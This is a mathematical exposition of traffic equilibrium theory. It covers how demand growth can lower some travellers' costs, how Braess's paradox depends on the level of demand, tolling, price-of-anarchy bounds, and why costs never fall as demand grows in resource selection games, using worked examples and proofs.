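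Now suppose 2 units of new traffic arrive that can use only the first road of the pair. They raise its cost to 2, and the single unit moves to the direct road, where its cost is still 2. The cost to the $M$ travellers falls to zero. Each unit of new traffic has a cost of 2, so the total is 6 whatever the size of $M$. If $M$ is 1,000, two extra units of demand cut the total cost from 1,002 to 6, and none of the existing travellers is worse off. The example depends on a large population using a road that is exactly at the edge of congestion.

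### When every demand doubles

One population's cost can fall even when all populations grow in the same proportion. Suppose 60 people travel from a to b, 30 from a to c and 6 from b to c. Of the a-to-c travellers, 18 go through b, so road bc carries 24 people and costs 24. If all three demands double, only 6 of the 60 a-to-c travellers go through b. Road bc then carries these 6 and the 12 b-to-c travellers, so the cost to b-to-c travellers falls from 24 to 18.

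| Population | Demand | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | 60 → 120 | 78 → 126 |
| a to c | 30 → 60 | 102 → 144 |
| b to c | 6 → 12 | 24 → 18 |

Doubling the b-to-c population alone would have raised its cost to 28, in line with Hall's theorem. But the 60 extra a-to-b travellers raise the cost of road ab so much that more a-to-c travellers leave road bc than b-to-c travellers join it.

The average cost per person still rises, from about 82 to 125, as the monotonicity inequality requires. The changes in cost, weighted by the original demands, add up to

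$$60\cdot 48+30\cdot 42+6\cdot(-6)=4104 ,$$

and dividing by the 96 original travellers gives the increase in the average, 42.75. A population can gain from proportional growth only if the others lose at least as much in this weighted sum. The total cost roughly triples, which is within the limits of two and four that Takalloo and Kwon's results give for doubled demand and affine costs.

If the original demands are multiplied by $t$, the b-to-c cost is $30-6t$ for $t$ between 5/7 and 2.5. It falls to 15 at $t=2.5$, when no a-to-c travellers are left on road bc. After that it rises as $6t$ and returns to its original value of 24 when demand has quadrupled.

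In general, proportional growth lowers the b-to-c cost when $\mu^{ab}>\mu^{ac}+2\mu^{bc}$. Similarly, it lowers the a-to-b cost when $\mu^{bc}>\mu^{ac}+2\mu^{ab}$, which the demands of 1, 20 and 100 easily satisfy. If all three demands grow by 10%, the a-to-b cost falls from 4 to 1.4. Because the cross effects are symmetric, growth in a-to-b demand alone lowers the total cost if 1% growth in all demands would lower the a-to-b cost by more than 1%. In this example, it would lower that cost by 6.5%.

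### Is this a paradox?

Fisk's *More paradoxes in the equilibrium assignment problem* includes further examples in which more car traffic lowers the cost of public transport journeys. Fujishige and colleagues regard a harmful cut in demand as a type of Braess paradox, like a harmful road improvement. They point out that such cuts are common in practice, for example when a new railway line draws commuters off the roads. If a railway from a to b took three of the four drivers off road ab in Fisk's network, the total cost on the roads would rise from 12,384 to 12,444. An appraisal of the railway that counted only the relief on road ab would miss this increase. Cominetti and colleagues cite a study by Fisk and Pallottino that found such effects could occur in Winnipeg.

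The fall in the b-to-c cost is hardly paradoxical by itself. The growing population in Fisk's network never benefits from its own growth, and the b-to-c travelers benefit in the same way as a shop's customers when a new attraction elsewhere draws other shoppers away. The fall in the total cost seems more paradoxical, because the network serves more people at a lower combined cost. Like Braess's paradox, it is possible only because equilibrium does not minimize the total cost.

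### What the effect requires

The effect in Fisk's network depends on the a-to-c travellers, because without them the other two populations would not affect each other. Their route through b must use both roads, so that travellers who leave road ab also leave road bc. They also need an alternative route that is competitive at the current demands. If the direct road had a fixed cost of 200 instead of 90, all 20 would go through b both before and after the growth in a-to-b travel. That growth would then raise the a-to-c travellers' cost and leave the b-to-c cost at 120.

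Without the b-to-c population, growth in either of the two remaining populations raises the other's cost. Improving road bc can still raise costs for the a-to-b travellers, because it can draw more a-to-c travellers onto road ab. A strong Braess paradox can therefore occur even when no population's growth lowers another's cost.

On other networks, a negative cross effect can occur with only two populations. Take a version of Braess's network in which 18 drivers can choose between two routes. One route starts with a road whose cost equals its load and ends with a road that always costs 12. The other has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. A link between the midpoints, whose cost also equals its load, lets drivers take both load-dependent roads and skip the fixed-cost ones. At equilibrium, 8 drivers take each original route and 2 take the link. Each load-dependent road then carries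 10 drivers, and every driver's cost is 22.

Adding 3 people who travel only along the link raises its cost enough that the 2 drivers who were using it return to the original routes. Each load-dependent road then carries 9 drivers instead of 10, and the cost to each of the 18 drivers falls to 21. The total cost falls from 396 to 387, even including the newcomers' cost of 3 each. Here the growing population displaces some members of the population that benefits, and its traffic has much the same effect as partly closing the link.

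## How Braess's paradox depends on the amount of traffic

The new link in Braess's own example slows every driver down when the demand is 6. With a demand of 2, it would cut the travel time from 61 to 52, and with a demand of 10 nobody would use it. We can follow the change from benefit to harm at every demand in a simpler version of his network, the one whose cost curve has kinks at demands of 1 and 2.

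### The four-node network at every demand

Drivers travel from O to D through one of two junctions, A and B. Roads OA and BD cost $x$ at load $x$, and roads AD and OB always cost 1. A free one-way link from A to B creates a third route, OABD, which uses both congestible roads. All drivers belong to a single population with demand $m$.

Suppose $g$ of the $m$ drivers take the link. The rest divide equally between the two outer routes, so each congestible road carries $(m+g)/2$. An outer route then costs $1+(m+g)/2$ and the link route costs $m+g$, which is lower when $m+g<2$. If $m$ is below 1, this holds even when everybody takes the link, so everybody does, and the cost is $2m$. If $m$ is between 1 and 2, drivers take the link until $m+g=2$, and the cost is 2. If $m$ is above 2, the link route costs more than the outer routes even when the link is empty, so nobody takes it, and the cost is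 $1+m/2$. Without the link, the cost is $1+m/2$ at every demand.

| Demand | Load on the link | Load on each congestible road | Cost with the link | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The link helps everyone when demand is below 2/3, harms everyone between 2/3 and 2, and makes no difference above 2. The harm is greatest at a demand of 1, where the link raises the cost by a factor of 4/3. A driver who takes the link replaces a fixed cost of 1 with a cost equal to the load on a congestible road. This lowers the driver's own cost whenever that load is below 1, but it delays everyone else on the road.

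As demand rises from 1 to 2, the load on the link falls from 1 to 0. Each newcomer displaces one driver from the link, and the two take the two outer routes, one on each. Together they use each congestible road once, just as the displaced driver did alone, so the loads on those roads stay at 1 and everyone's cost stays at 2. In keeping with Hall's theorem, the added demand does not lower anyone's cost.

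### Tolling the link and closing it

A planner who suspects the link of doing harm might try making it slightly less attractive, for instance with a traffic light. Suppose this adds a toll of $\tau$, in time or money, for each driver on the link. The link route is then cheaper than the outer routes only while $m+g<2-2\tau$, and for demands below 2 the equilibrium cost becomes

$$\begin{cases}2m+\tau & \text{if } \tau\le 1-m,\\ 2-\tau & \text{if } 1-m\le\tau\le 1-m/2,\\ 1+m/2 & \text{if } \tau\ge 1-m/2.\end{cases}$$

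At demands between 1 and 2, the first case cannot arise, so every increase in the toll lowers everyone's cost by the amount of the increase until the link is empty. Even the drivers who pay the toll gain, because their time on the two congestible roads falls by twice the increase in the toll. This follows from the relation between load responses and cost responses. Because one more driver lowers the load on the link by one, one more unit of fixed cost on the link lowers the equilibrium cost by one.

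When demand is between 2/3 and 1, the experiment would mislead the planner, because a small toll raises everyone's cost even though closing the link would lower it. At a demand of 0.8, a toll of up to 0.2 changes nobody's route, so the cost rises with the toll, from 1.6 to 1.8. A higher toll drives some people off the link, and the cost starts to fall. It is back to 1.6 at a toll of 0.4 and reaches 1.4 at a toll of 0.6, when the link is empty.

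A trial that starts from a closed link can mislead in the opposite direction. At a demand of 0.5, the cost is 1.25 with the link closed and 1 with it open. If the planner opens the link with a toll of 0.75 and gradually lowers it, the cost first climbs to 1.5, at a toll of 0.5, and then falls to 1. *Braess' Paradox in a Transportation Two-Terminal Network* (Taguchi, 1982) characterized the paradox by the sensitivity of travel cost to the flow through a new road. In this example, the cost rises with the first few drivers on the link, which wrongly suggests that opening it fully would raise the cost.

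These figures treat the toll as a pure loss. If the operator collects it as money and shares the revenue equally among all drivers, a toll of 1/2 gives the lowest possible total cost at every demand. With $g$ drivers on the link, the total travel cost is

$$\frac{(m+g)^2}{2}+(m-g),$$

which is smallest when $m+g$ is as close to 1 as possible. A central planner would send everyone over the link up to a demand of 1/2, send $1-m$ of them between 1/2 and 1, and leave it empty above that. With a toll of 1/2, drivers choose the link exactly as long as $m+g<1$, so they do the same of their own accord. At a demand of 0.8 the average cost after the refund is 1.375, slightly better than the 1.4 that closure achieves.

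Above a demand of 1, the link is therefore useless even with ideal tolls. In *Braess' paradox*, Pas and Principio (1997) found that whether a new link helps depends on the cost functions and the demand. In some cases it fails to reduce total travel time even when users pay the marginal cost of their journeys, and in others it helps only if they do.

### The range of demand in other four-node networks

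Pas and Principio also proved that, on a network like Braess's with given cost functions, the paradox occurs only at intermediate demands. Let the congestible roads cost $ax$, the other two roads $b+a'x$ and the link $t+a'x$, with $a>a'$ and $b>t$. As Zverovich and Avineri (2012), in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, restate the result, the link raises costs if and only if

$$\frac{2(b-t)}{3a+a'}<m<\frac{2(b-t)}{a-a'} .$$

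With $a=b=1$ and $a'=t=0$, the range is 2/3 to 2. The upper limit is always at least three times the lower one, and it grows without bound as $a'$ approaches $a$.

Braess's figures are $a=10$, $a'=1$, $b=50$ and $t=10$, so his paradox occurs at demands between about 2.58 and 8.89. At his demand of 6, the link raises the cost by 11%. The increase is larger at a demand of about 3.64, the largest at which everybody takes the link, where the cost is 86.4 instead of 70, an increase of 23%. These calculations assume a fixed number of drivers. If a higher cost deters some people from travelling, the link also reduces demand, as Levinson (2026) calculated for the same network in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*.

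Zverovich and Avineri extended the analysis to arbitrary linear costs on all five roads. In one of their examples, with five different cost functions, the link increases travel time when demand is between 0.93 and 8.59. Above that range, the link has no effect. They call this a pseudo-paradox and believe it is more common than the paradox. If the two roads leaving the origin have the same cost function, and so do the two roads entering the destination, the link has no effect at any demand. Drivers can then reach the destination equally quickly through junction A or junction B, and they have no reason to cross from one to the other.

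The exact condition for the paradox to occur at some demand, which Zverovich published in 2021, consists of three inequalities. Write $a$ for the slope of a road's cost and $b$ for its fixed cost. Let $p=b_{OB}-b_{OA}-b_{AB}$ be the fixed cost that drivers save by reaching B through A, and let $q=b_{AD}-b_{AB}-b_{BD}$ be the fixed cost they save by leaving A through B. The condition is

$$a_{OA}\,a_{BD}>a_{AD}\,a_{OB},\qquad a_{OA}\,q+a_{AD}\,p>0,\qquad a_{OB}\,q+a_{BD}\,p>0 .$$

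For the paradox to occur, the link must lead drivers onto roads that are more sensitive to traffic than the ones they leave, and it must attract them by lowering their fixed costs.

In *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, Moreira and Zverovich (2026) apply this condition to roads grouped into classes, such as motorways, main roads and local roads. Each step down the hierarchy multiplies a road's fixed cost by $k$ and its slope by $l$. They prove that the paradox cannot occur at any demand if $k$ and $l$ are equal and greater than 1. Every road's cost function is then a multiple of the same function, so a road with a lower fixed cost is also less sensitive to traffic. With $k=1.1$ and each road's class drawn at random from ten, they find that at most 1.1% of the possible assignments allow the paradox, whatever the demand and whatever the value of $l$ above 1. When they also draw $k$ and $l$ at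 random in simulations, the probability of the paradox is generally very low, though it varies with the assumed distributions.

Other researchers have found the paradox to be widespread. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that in almost all large random networks of a certain kind, there is some demand at which closing a suitable set of roads lowers the equilibrium cost by a constant factor. Moreira and Zverovich studied one given link in a network of five roads, whereas Valiant and Roughgarden chose the demand and the roads to close after seeing the whole network. Steinberg and Zangwill concluded in 1983 that a new route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not, but they assumed that drivers would keep using all the old routes after it opened. In the four-node example, that assumption excludes every demand up to 1, including all those at which the link helps.

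### Every harmful route helps at some lower demand

A route that does harm at one demand must have helped at a lower one. Verbree and Cherukuri prove this for one population with affine costs, using the minimum potential $V$, whose slope is the equilibrium cost. Let $V^0$ and $\lambda^0$ be the minimum potential and the equilibrium cost without the route. Removing a route leaves fewer possible loads to choose from, so $V^0$ is never below $V$. Both are zero when nobody travels, and hence

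$$\int_0^m\bigl(\lambda^0(z)-\lambda(z)\bigr)\,dz=V^0(m)-V(m)\ge 0 .$$

The integral sums the route's benefit over all demands from 0 to $m$, counting harm as negative. If the route harmed drivers at demand $m$ and helped at no lower demand, the integral would be negative. The argument uses only the slope of $V$, so it also works for non-affine cost functions.

At a level of demand where drivers can do without the route, $V$ and $V^0$ are equal, and the benefits and harms up to that level cancel. In the four-node example, the benefit at demands between 0 and 2/3 adds up to 1/3, as does the harm between 2/3 and 2. Suppose that demand varies over the day and spends equal time at every level from 0 to 2. Averaged over time, the cost per driver is the same with the link as without it. But more people travel in the busy hours, when the link does harm, so averaged over drivers the link raises the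 cost from 1.67 to 1.83. Verbree and Cherukuri prove that, over a range of demand that ends where drivers can do without a route, the route never lowers the average cost weighted by demand in this way.

The integral also limits the range of demand over which the paradox can occur. With affine costs, both cost curves eventually become straight lines. If the route's harm then stayed constant or grew, the accumulated harm would eventually exceed any earlier benefit, which the integral rules out. If the harm shrank linearly, it would reach zero. Verbree and Cherukuri conclude that beyond some finite demand, removing routes never lowers the cost.

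Nagurney (2010), in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases*, derived a formula for how much demand must rise before drivers stop using the harmful route. In Braess's example, it must rise by 2 8/9, from 6 to 8 8/9. Her theorem allows the cost of a link to depend on traffic on other links, but it assumes that drivers use every route both before and after the change in demand. She suggests that this may reflect a "wisdom of crowds", since drivers abandon the harmful route without being told to.

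Drivers who abandon the link as demand grows may, however, return to it at higher demand. Verbree and Cherukuri add a fourth route to a four-node network and find that the link route carries all the traffic up to a demand of 0.5, then gradually loses it until the route is empty at 3.5. At about 3.9, drivers begin to use the fourth route, which bypasses the second congestible road. This makes the link route competitive again, and it stays in use at every demand from 6 onwards. The link then lowers the cost only slightly, for instance from about 113.9 to 113.7 at a demand of 100. A planner who removed the empty link at a demand of 3.5 would have had no reason to expect this later benefit.

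### Detecting the paradox

A large network has too many possible sets of roads to compare the costs with and without each one. Verbree and Cherukuri offer two quick tests for one population with affine costs. The first checks how the equilibrium changes when demand rises slightly. If the network can reach its new equilibrium only by reducing traffic on some route, then closing some set of routes would lower the cost at the current demand. In the four-node example, this test detects the paradox from a demand of 1 up to 2, where traffic on the link falls as demand rises. It misses the paradox from 2/3 to 1, as a small toll does, because traffic on the link still rises with demand in that range.

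The second test does find that range. At high demand the cost follows a final straight line, here $1+m/2$, which can be computed directly. If the actual cost at some lower demand is above the extension of that line, the paradox occurs at that demand. Neither test finds every case, and the complete test they give requires searching all possible sets of routes.

In *On the Severity of Braess's Paradox* (2006), Roughgarden showed that choosing the best roads to close is NP-hard, so an algorithm that does this efficiently on all large networks is unlikely to exist. With affine costs, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a result within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best, and leaving every road open already guarantees a factor of 4/3.

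The best option may also be to close a path but leave all its roads open. Verbree and Cherukuri give an example in which removing one path lowers everyone's cost, although removing any road would not. On a street network, a planner could do this by banning one turn.

### How severe the paradox can be

The factor of 4/3 is the worst that affine costs allow, on any network. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), and a short proof starts from the frozen-cost inequality. Let $x$ be the equilibrium loads, let $y$ be any other loads that meet the same demands, and write $C$ for the total cost. With costs $a_rx+b_r$,

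$$C(x)\le\sum_r(a_rx_r+b_r)\,y_r=C(y)+\sum_r a_r(x_r-y_r)\,y_r .$$

The product $(x_r-y_r)y_r$ is at most $x_r^2/4$, so the last sum is at most a quarter of $C(x)$. Hence $C(x)\le\tfrac43C(y)$. Since $y$ can be the equilibrium after some roads close, no closure reduces the total cost by more than a quarter. With one population, all drivers have the same cost, so the same limit applies to each driver's cost.

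This limit also holds for the total cost when there are several populations, but not for each population's cost. Suppose a population of size 0.01 has a road of cost $x$ to itself, and a new road elsewhere brings one unit of other traffic onto that road. The small population's cost rises from 0.01 to 1.01, about a hundredfold, while the total changes little.

Steeper cost functions make the paradox worse. Suppose the congestible roads in the four-node network have zero cost up to a load of 1/2 and cost $2x-1$ at higher loads $x$. At a demand of 1 without the link, half the drivers use each congestible road, so each driver's cost is 1. With the link, every driver uses both congestible roads and has a cost of 2. The link still lowers drivers' costs when demand is below 3/4, but raises them when demand is between 3/4 and 2.

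This doubling is the largest increase possible on four nodes with one population and continuous nondecreasing cost functions. Roughgarden proved that closing roads in a network with $n$ nodes reduces the cost by at most a factor of $n/2$, rounded down, and that some networks reach this limit. *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing* (Lin, Roughgarden, Tardos and Walkover, 2011) proves that closing $k$ roads reduces the cost by at most a factor of $k+1$, so adding a single road can at most double the cost, as in the four-node network.

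With two populations, these limits no longer hold. Lin and colleagues constructed networks, related to the Fibonacci numbers, in which the harm, measured by the highest cost to any population, grows exponentially with the size of the network. They also proved an exponential upper limit on the harm. These networks need carefully chosen cost functions, so the result does not show that such harm is likely on real roads.

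### Equilibrium compared with twice the demand

For arbitrary cost functions, the total cost at equilibrium can exceed the minimum possible total by any factor. For example, suppose a demand of 1 is split between two parallel roads with costs 1 and $x^p$, where $x$ is the traffic on the second road. At equilibrium everyone uses the second road, for a total cost of 1. If $p$ is large, a planner can divert a few drivers to the first road and bring the second road's cost, and therefore the total, close to zero.

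Roughgarden and Tardos found a comparison that holds regardless of the cost functions. The total cost at equilibrium is never more than the planner's minimum for twice the demand. To prove it, let $x$ be the equilibrium loads and $y$ the planner's loads when every population is twice as large. At the frozen equilibrium costs, each player in the larger population pays at least the old equilibrium cost, so

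$$\sum_r c_r(x_r)\,y_r\ge 2C(x).$$

We now replace the frozen costs $c_r(x_r)$ with the actual costs $c_r(y_r)$. On resources where $y_r\ge x_r$, the actual cost is no lower than the frozen one. On each of the others, the resource's contribution to the total cost falls by at most $c_r(x_r)\,y_r\le c_r(x_r)\,x_r$. The total reduction is therefore at most $C(x)$, which leaves $C(y)\ge C(x)$.

The theorem also implies that improving the roads can reduce total cost at least as much as controlling the traffic. Suppose an engineer improves every road so that its cost at load $x$ becomes half its old cost at load $x/2$. The total cost at equilibrium on the improved roads is then no more than the minimum total cost a planner could achieve on the old ones. For a queue with average delay $1/(u-x)$, where $u$ is the capacity, this improvement amounts to doubling the capacity.

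With affine costs, the total cost at equilibrium is at most the total cost of any flow that serves a quarter more demand. Let $x$ be the equilibrium and $y$ the larger flow. The frozen-cost inequality gives $\tfrac54C(x)\le\sum_r c_r(x_r)\,y_r$, and the right-hand side is at most $C(y)+\tfrac14C(x)$ by the argument for the factor of 4/3, so $C(x)\le C(y)$. In the four-node network with the link open, the equilibrium total at a demand of 1 is 2, and a planner could serve a demand of about 1.24 for the same total.

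### Inefficiency as a function of demand

The price of anarchy is the equilibrium total divided by the planner's minimum for the same demand. Most research on it has looked for the worst case over all networks and demands. On a fixed network, it can vary a good deal with the traffic. In the four-node network with the link, it is

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] \dfrac{4m^2}{4m-1} & \text{if } \tfrac12\le m\le 1,\\[6pt] \dfrac{4}{2+m} & \text{if } 1\le m\le 2,\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } m\ge 2.\end{cases}$$

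The price of anarchy reaches its maximum of 4/3 at a demand of 1. At demands between 1/2 and 2/3, all drivers use the link at equilibrium. This is inefficient because a planner would put fewer drivers on it, but the cost is still lower than it would be without the link. From a demand of 1 upwards, a planner would not use the link at all, so the price of anarchy equals the factor by which the link raises the cost.

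The sharp peak at 1 is typical of affine costs. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) proves that, with such costs, the price of anarchy can reach its maximum only at a break point, a demand at which the set of lowest-cost routes changes. Between neighbouring break points, it either moves in one direction or falls to a minimum and then rises. Finding the worst level of traffic therefore requires checking only the break points. There are finitely many, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For other cost functions, the paper gives examples with infinitely many break points.

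Their analysis uses the fact that, when costs are affine, halving the equilibrium loads for a demand of $2m$ gives the planner's best loads for a demand of $m$. This works because the planner balances marginal costs, $2a_rx_r+b_r$, which equal the ordinary costs at twice the load. In the four-node network, drivers begin to leave the link at a demand of 1, so a planner would begin to move them off it at 1/2.

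The return to full efficiency at high demand also has a general explanation. With affine costs, the total cost is $2\Phi(x)-\sum_r b_rx_r$. The equilibrium loads $x$ minimize $\Phi$, so comparing them with the planner's loads $y$ gives

$$C(x)-C(y)\le\sum_r b_r\,(y_r-x_r).$$

The waste is no more than the extra fixed costs that drivers incur under the planner's routing, and these grow at most in proportion to demand. If every route includes a congestible road, the total cost grows with the square of demand, so the price of anarchy tends to 1 as demand increases. In very heavy traffic, perfect coordination would therefore save drivers only a small fraction of the large amount of time they lose.

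With several populations, demand can grow in different proportions. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (October 2026) examines how smoothly the price of anarchy varies with all the demands at once. It also cites a proof of convergence in heavy traffic that allows the populations to grow in arbitrary patterns.

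## Resource selection games, where more players never lower a cost

In a resource selection game, each player picks a single resource from an allowed set. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz prove that if the cost functions of such a game are continuous and nondecreasing, the equilibrium cost of every resource is a continuous and nondecreasing function of every population's demand. Because each player uses only one resource, newcomers cannot free space the way they can on a road network, where they may displace a traveller from a two-road route but fill only one of the roads.

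A population's equilibrium cost is the lowest cost among its allowed resources, so it cannot fall when any population grows. Total cost rises by at least the newcomers' costs, because no existing player's cost falls.

If each extra unit of load raises a resource's cost by at most $K$, then each extra unit of demand, whichever population it joins, raises that resource's equilibrium cost by at most $K$. In other words, the equilibrium cost is Lipschitz in demand, with the same constant as the cost function. For example, if an internet provider has bandwidth $b$ and cost $x/b$, then ten new customers in the market raise its equilibrium cost by at most $10/b$, even if they sign up with its rivals and push other customers towards it.

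Cominetti and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for loads. When the cost functions are strictly increasing, raising any demand never lowers the load on any resource. So no resource empties as traffic grows, as one link in Braess's network does. The limit on costs follows because the loads always add up to the total demand. When ten players arrive and no load falls, the load on any one resource can rise by at most ten.

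### Proof by contradiction

An argument close to the one that Cominetti and colleagues use for loads proves that costs cannot fall. Suppose that some demands rise, none falls, and yet the costs of some resources fall. Let $M$ be the set of these resources. A resource's cost can fall only if its load falls, so $M$ holds fewer players in total than before. No population has shrunk, so at least one population must have fewer players inside $M$ and more outside it. That population used some resource $r$ in $M$ before the change, and it uses some resource $s$ outside $M$ after it. Write $c$ for the resource costs before the change and $c'$ for those after it. Then

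$$c_r\le c_s\le c'_s\le c'_r<c_r ,$$

which is impossible. The first inequality holds because the population used $r$ when it could have used $s$, and the second because $s$ is outside $M$. The third holds because the population now uses $s$ although $r$ is open to it, and the last because $r$ is in $M$.

When costs are strictly increasing, a resource's load falls only if its cost falls, so adding players never lowers the loads either. The proof allows several populations to grow at once, by any amount. It compares two equilibria directly and does not need continuous cost functions.

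If the cost functions are not continuous, however, an equilibrium may not exist. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz give an example with a demand of 5 and two resources. The first resource costs $x$ at load $x$. The second also costs $x$ up to a load of 2, but $x+1$ above that. If the second has a load of 2 or less, it costs at most 2 and the first costs at least 3, so users of the first want to switch. If the second has a load above 2, it costs more than 3 and the first costs less than 3, so users of the second want to switch.

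### Choosing an equilibrium when costs have flat parts

When cost functions have flat parts, a game can have many equilibria, and the load on a resource may fall as demand grows just because a different equilibrium is selected. For example, if two roads each always take ten minutes, everyone may use the first road in an equilibrium for a demand of 2 and the second road in an equilibrium for a demand of 3. The load on the first road then falls from 2 to 0.

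Cominetti and colleagues show that one can always choose an equilibrium for each set of demands so that no load falls as demand grows. They add a small amount $2\varepsilon x$ to each resource's cost at load $x$. Every cost is then strictly increasing, so the loads are unique, and none falls as demand grows. The change adds $\varepsilon\sum_r x_r^2$ to Beckmann's potential. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the loads approach those of the original game's equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared loads. Since no load falls with demand at any positive $\varepsilon$, none falls in the limit.

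On the two ten-minute roads, this method gives the even split, so the load on each road rises from 1 to 1.5. Other small additions to the costs also work but may lead to different equilibria. One of them gives the equilibrium whose loads have the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

### Containers, balloons and pistons

Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz arrived at their theorem by imagining a hydraulic machine that finds the equilibrium. Each resource is an open container, shaped so that pouring in an amount $x$ of liquid fills it to a height equal to the resource's cost at load $x$. A resource with cost $x$ is a straight-sided box, one with cost $x+1$ is the same box with its floor raised by 1, and one with cost $x/b$ is a box $b$ times as wide.

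Each population is a quantity of liquid equal to its demand. The liquid sits in balloons, one in each container that the population may use, and thin tubes connect these balloons. The liquid can therefore flow between the resources its population may use but cannot reach any others.

A piston then descends into each container, all at the same height and speed. When a piston meets the balloons, it squeezes them and pushes liquid through the tubes into other containers. It stops when every container that the liquid beneath it could reach is full up to its own piston. The remaining pistons continue until they stop too. The height at which each piston stops is the equilibrium cost of its resource.

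In the three-road example, the roads cost $x+1$, $x$ and $x+2$, population α may use roads 1 and 2, and population β may use roads 2 and 3. The machine for this example has three containers, with floors at heights 1, 0 and 2. Suppose that α has a demand of 1 and β a demand of 6, and that all the liquid starts in container 2, where it stands 7 high. As the pistons descend below 7, they drive liquid out of container 2 into the other two. At a height of 4, container 2 has room for 4 units and container 3 for 2, so together they hold exactly β's 6 units. Pistons 2 and 3 therefore stop there, with all of α's liquid in container 1. Piston 1 continues down to a height of 2, where α's 1 unit fills the space between the piston and the floor. The final piston heights of 2, 4 and 4 are the equilibrium costs for these demands.

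The final position is always an equilibrium. When a piston stops, none of the liquid under it can reach a container whose piston is still moving, so no player on that resource can switch to one with a lower cost. If the liquid starts in an equilibrium distribution, the pistons come down without moving any of it. The stopping heights do not depend on where the liquid starts, which again shows that all equilibria have the same resource costs.

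In the machine, Beckmann's potential divided by the total demand is the height of the liquid's centre of mass. The pistons push the centre of mass as low as the tubes allow.

Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz also prove that at equilibrium no group of players can switch resources together so that all of them gain. In Braess's network, by contrast, drivers can all gain by switching together. In the four-node example with a demand of 1, everyone takes the link at a cost of 2, but each would have a cost of 1.5 if they all agreed to avoid it.

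### A formula for the highest cost

The pistons that stop first mark the costliest resources, and there is a formula for their cost. For any set $S$ of resources, take the players who are confined to it, meaning that all their allowed resources are in $S$. Spread them over $S$ so that every resource in $S$ has the same cost, ignoring which of these players may use which resource. Let $E(S)$ be this common cost, and leave $S$ out if no such spread exists. The highest resource cost at equilibrium is then

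$$\max_r c_r(x_r)=\max_S E(S).$$

The highest cost cannot be below $E(S)$ for any $S$. If every resource in $S$ cost less than $E(S)$, each would have a smaller load than in the level spread, and $S$ could not hold all the players confined to it. To show that $E(S)$ equals the highest cost for some $S$, let $P$ be the set of all resources with the highest cost at equilibrium. Anyone who uses a resource in $P$ must be confined to $P$, because a player who could use a lower-cost resource would switch to it. The equilibrium therefore spreads exactly the players confined to $P$ over $P$ at a common cost, so $E(P)$ is the highest cost. This proof assumes that an equilibrium exists. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz give a longer proof without that assumption and use the formula to construct an equilibrium.

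The other costs can be found by removing the highest-cost resources and the players who can use only those resources. The remaining players keep the rest of their allowed resources. The formula then gives the highest cost in this smaller game, which is the next highest cost in the original. Repeating this until no resources are left gives every cost, without working out which resource each player uses.

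In the three-road example, only three sets of roads have players confined to them. These sets have the following level costs at three pairs of demands.

| Set of roads | Players confined to it | Demands 3 and 3 | Demands 4.5 and 3 | Demands 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | α | 2 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | β | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | α and β | 3 | 3.5 | 3.33 |

No player is confined to a single road, so the level cost of any single road is its cost when empty, which is never the highest in this example. We can rule out the pair of roads 1 and 3 because their costs differ when both are empty.

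When α and β each have a demand of 3, the set of all three roads gives the maximum, so every road costs 3. If α's demand grows to 4.5, the loads on roads 1, 2 and 3 rise from 2, 3 and 1 to 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and every road costs 3.5. When α's demand is 1 and β's is 6, roads 2 and 3 cost the most, at 4 each. Removing those two roads and β leaves α with road 1, at a cost of 2.

Sometimes several sets reach the maximum. If the cost functions are strictly increasing, the costliest resources are all those that belong to at least one such set. This rule can fail when a cost function has a flat part. Suppose that one player is confined to a resource with cost $x$, and three players are confined to another resource whose cost is $x$ up to 2 and stays at 2 after that. The second resource alone has a level cost of 2. The two resources together also have a level cost of 2, because four players could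 split evenly between them. But the first resource costs only 1 at equilibrium, since none of the three players on the second may move there. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz therefore add a check that the players can produce the level spread.

With $n$ resources there are $2^n-1$ sets to check, more than a million for $n=20$. Minimizing Beckmann's potential is quicker for most large games, and the formula is more useful in proofs. For example, it implies that adding players cannot lower the highest cost, because the number of players confined to each set never falls. To prove the same for the lower-cost resources, Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz use the fact that closing some resources never lowers the cost of those that stay open, even if the players left with no resource drop out of the game.

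### Populations that act as one

Growth in one population does not always affect another. If β's demand stays at 3 while α grows, the costs in the three-road example change as follows.

| Demand of α | Cost to α | Cost to β | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 26.25 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 11 | 6 | 5 | 81 |

While α's demand is below 1.5, all its drivers take road 1, and each added unit of demand raises α's cost by 1 and leaves β's unchanged. Between 1.5 and 9, both populations use road 2 or could switch to it at no extra cost, and each added unit raises both costs by a third. Above 9, β uses only road 3, so further growth in α doesn't change β's cost. It raises α's own cost by a half per unit, because α is the only population using roads 1 and 2.

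Cominetti and colleagues divide the possible demands into regions according to which populations have higher costs than others. When β's demand is at least 2, the two costs are equal as long as

$$\frac{\mu^\beta}{2}\le\mu^\alpha\le 2\mu^\beta+3 .$$

Within this region the loads depend only on the total demand $D=\mu^\alpha+\mu^\beta$, and both costs are $1+D/3$, so a newcomer has the same effect on everyone's cost whichever population they join.

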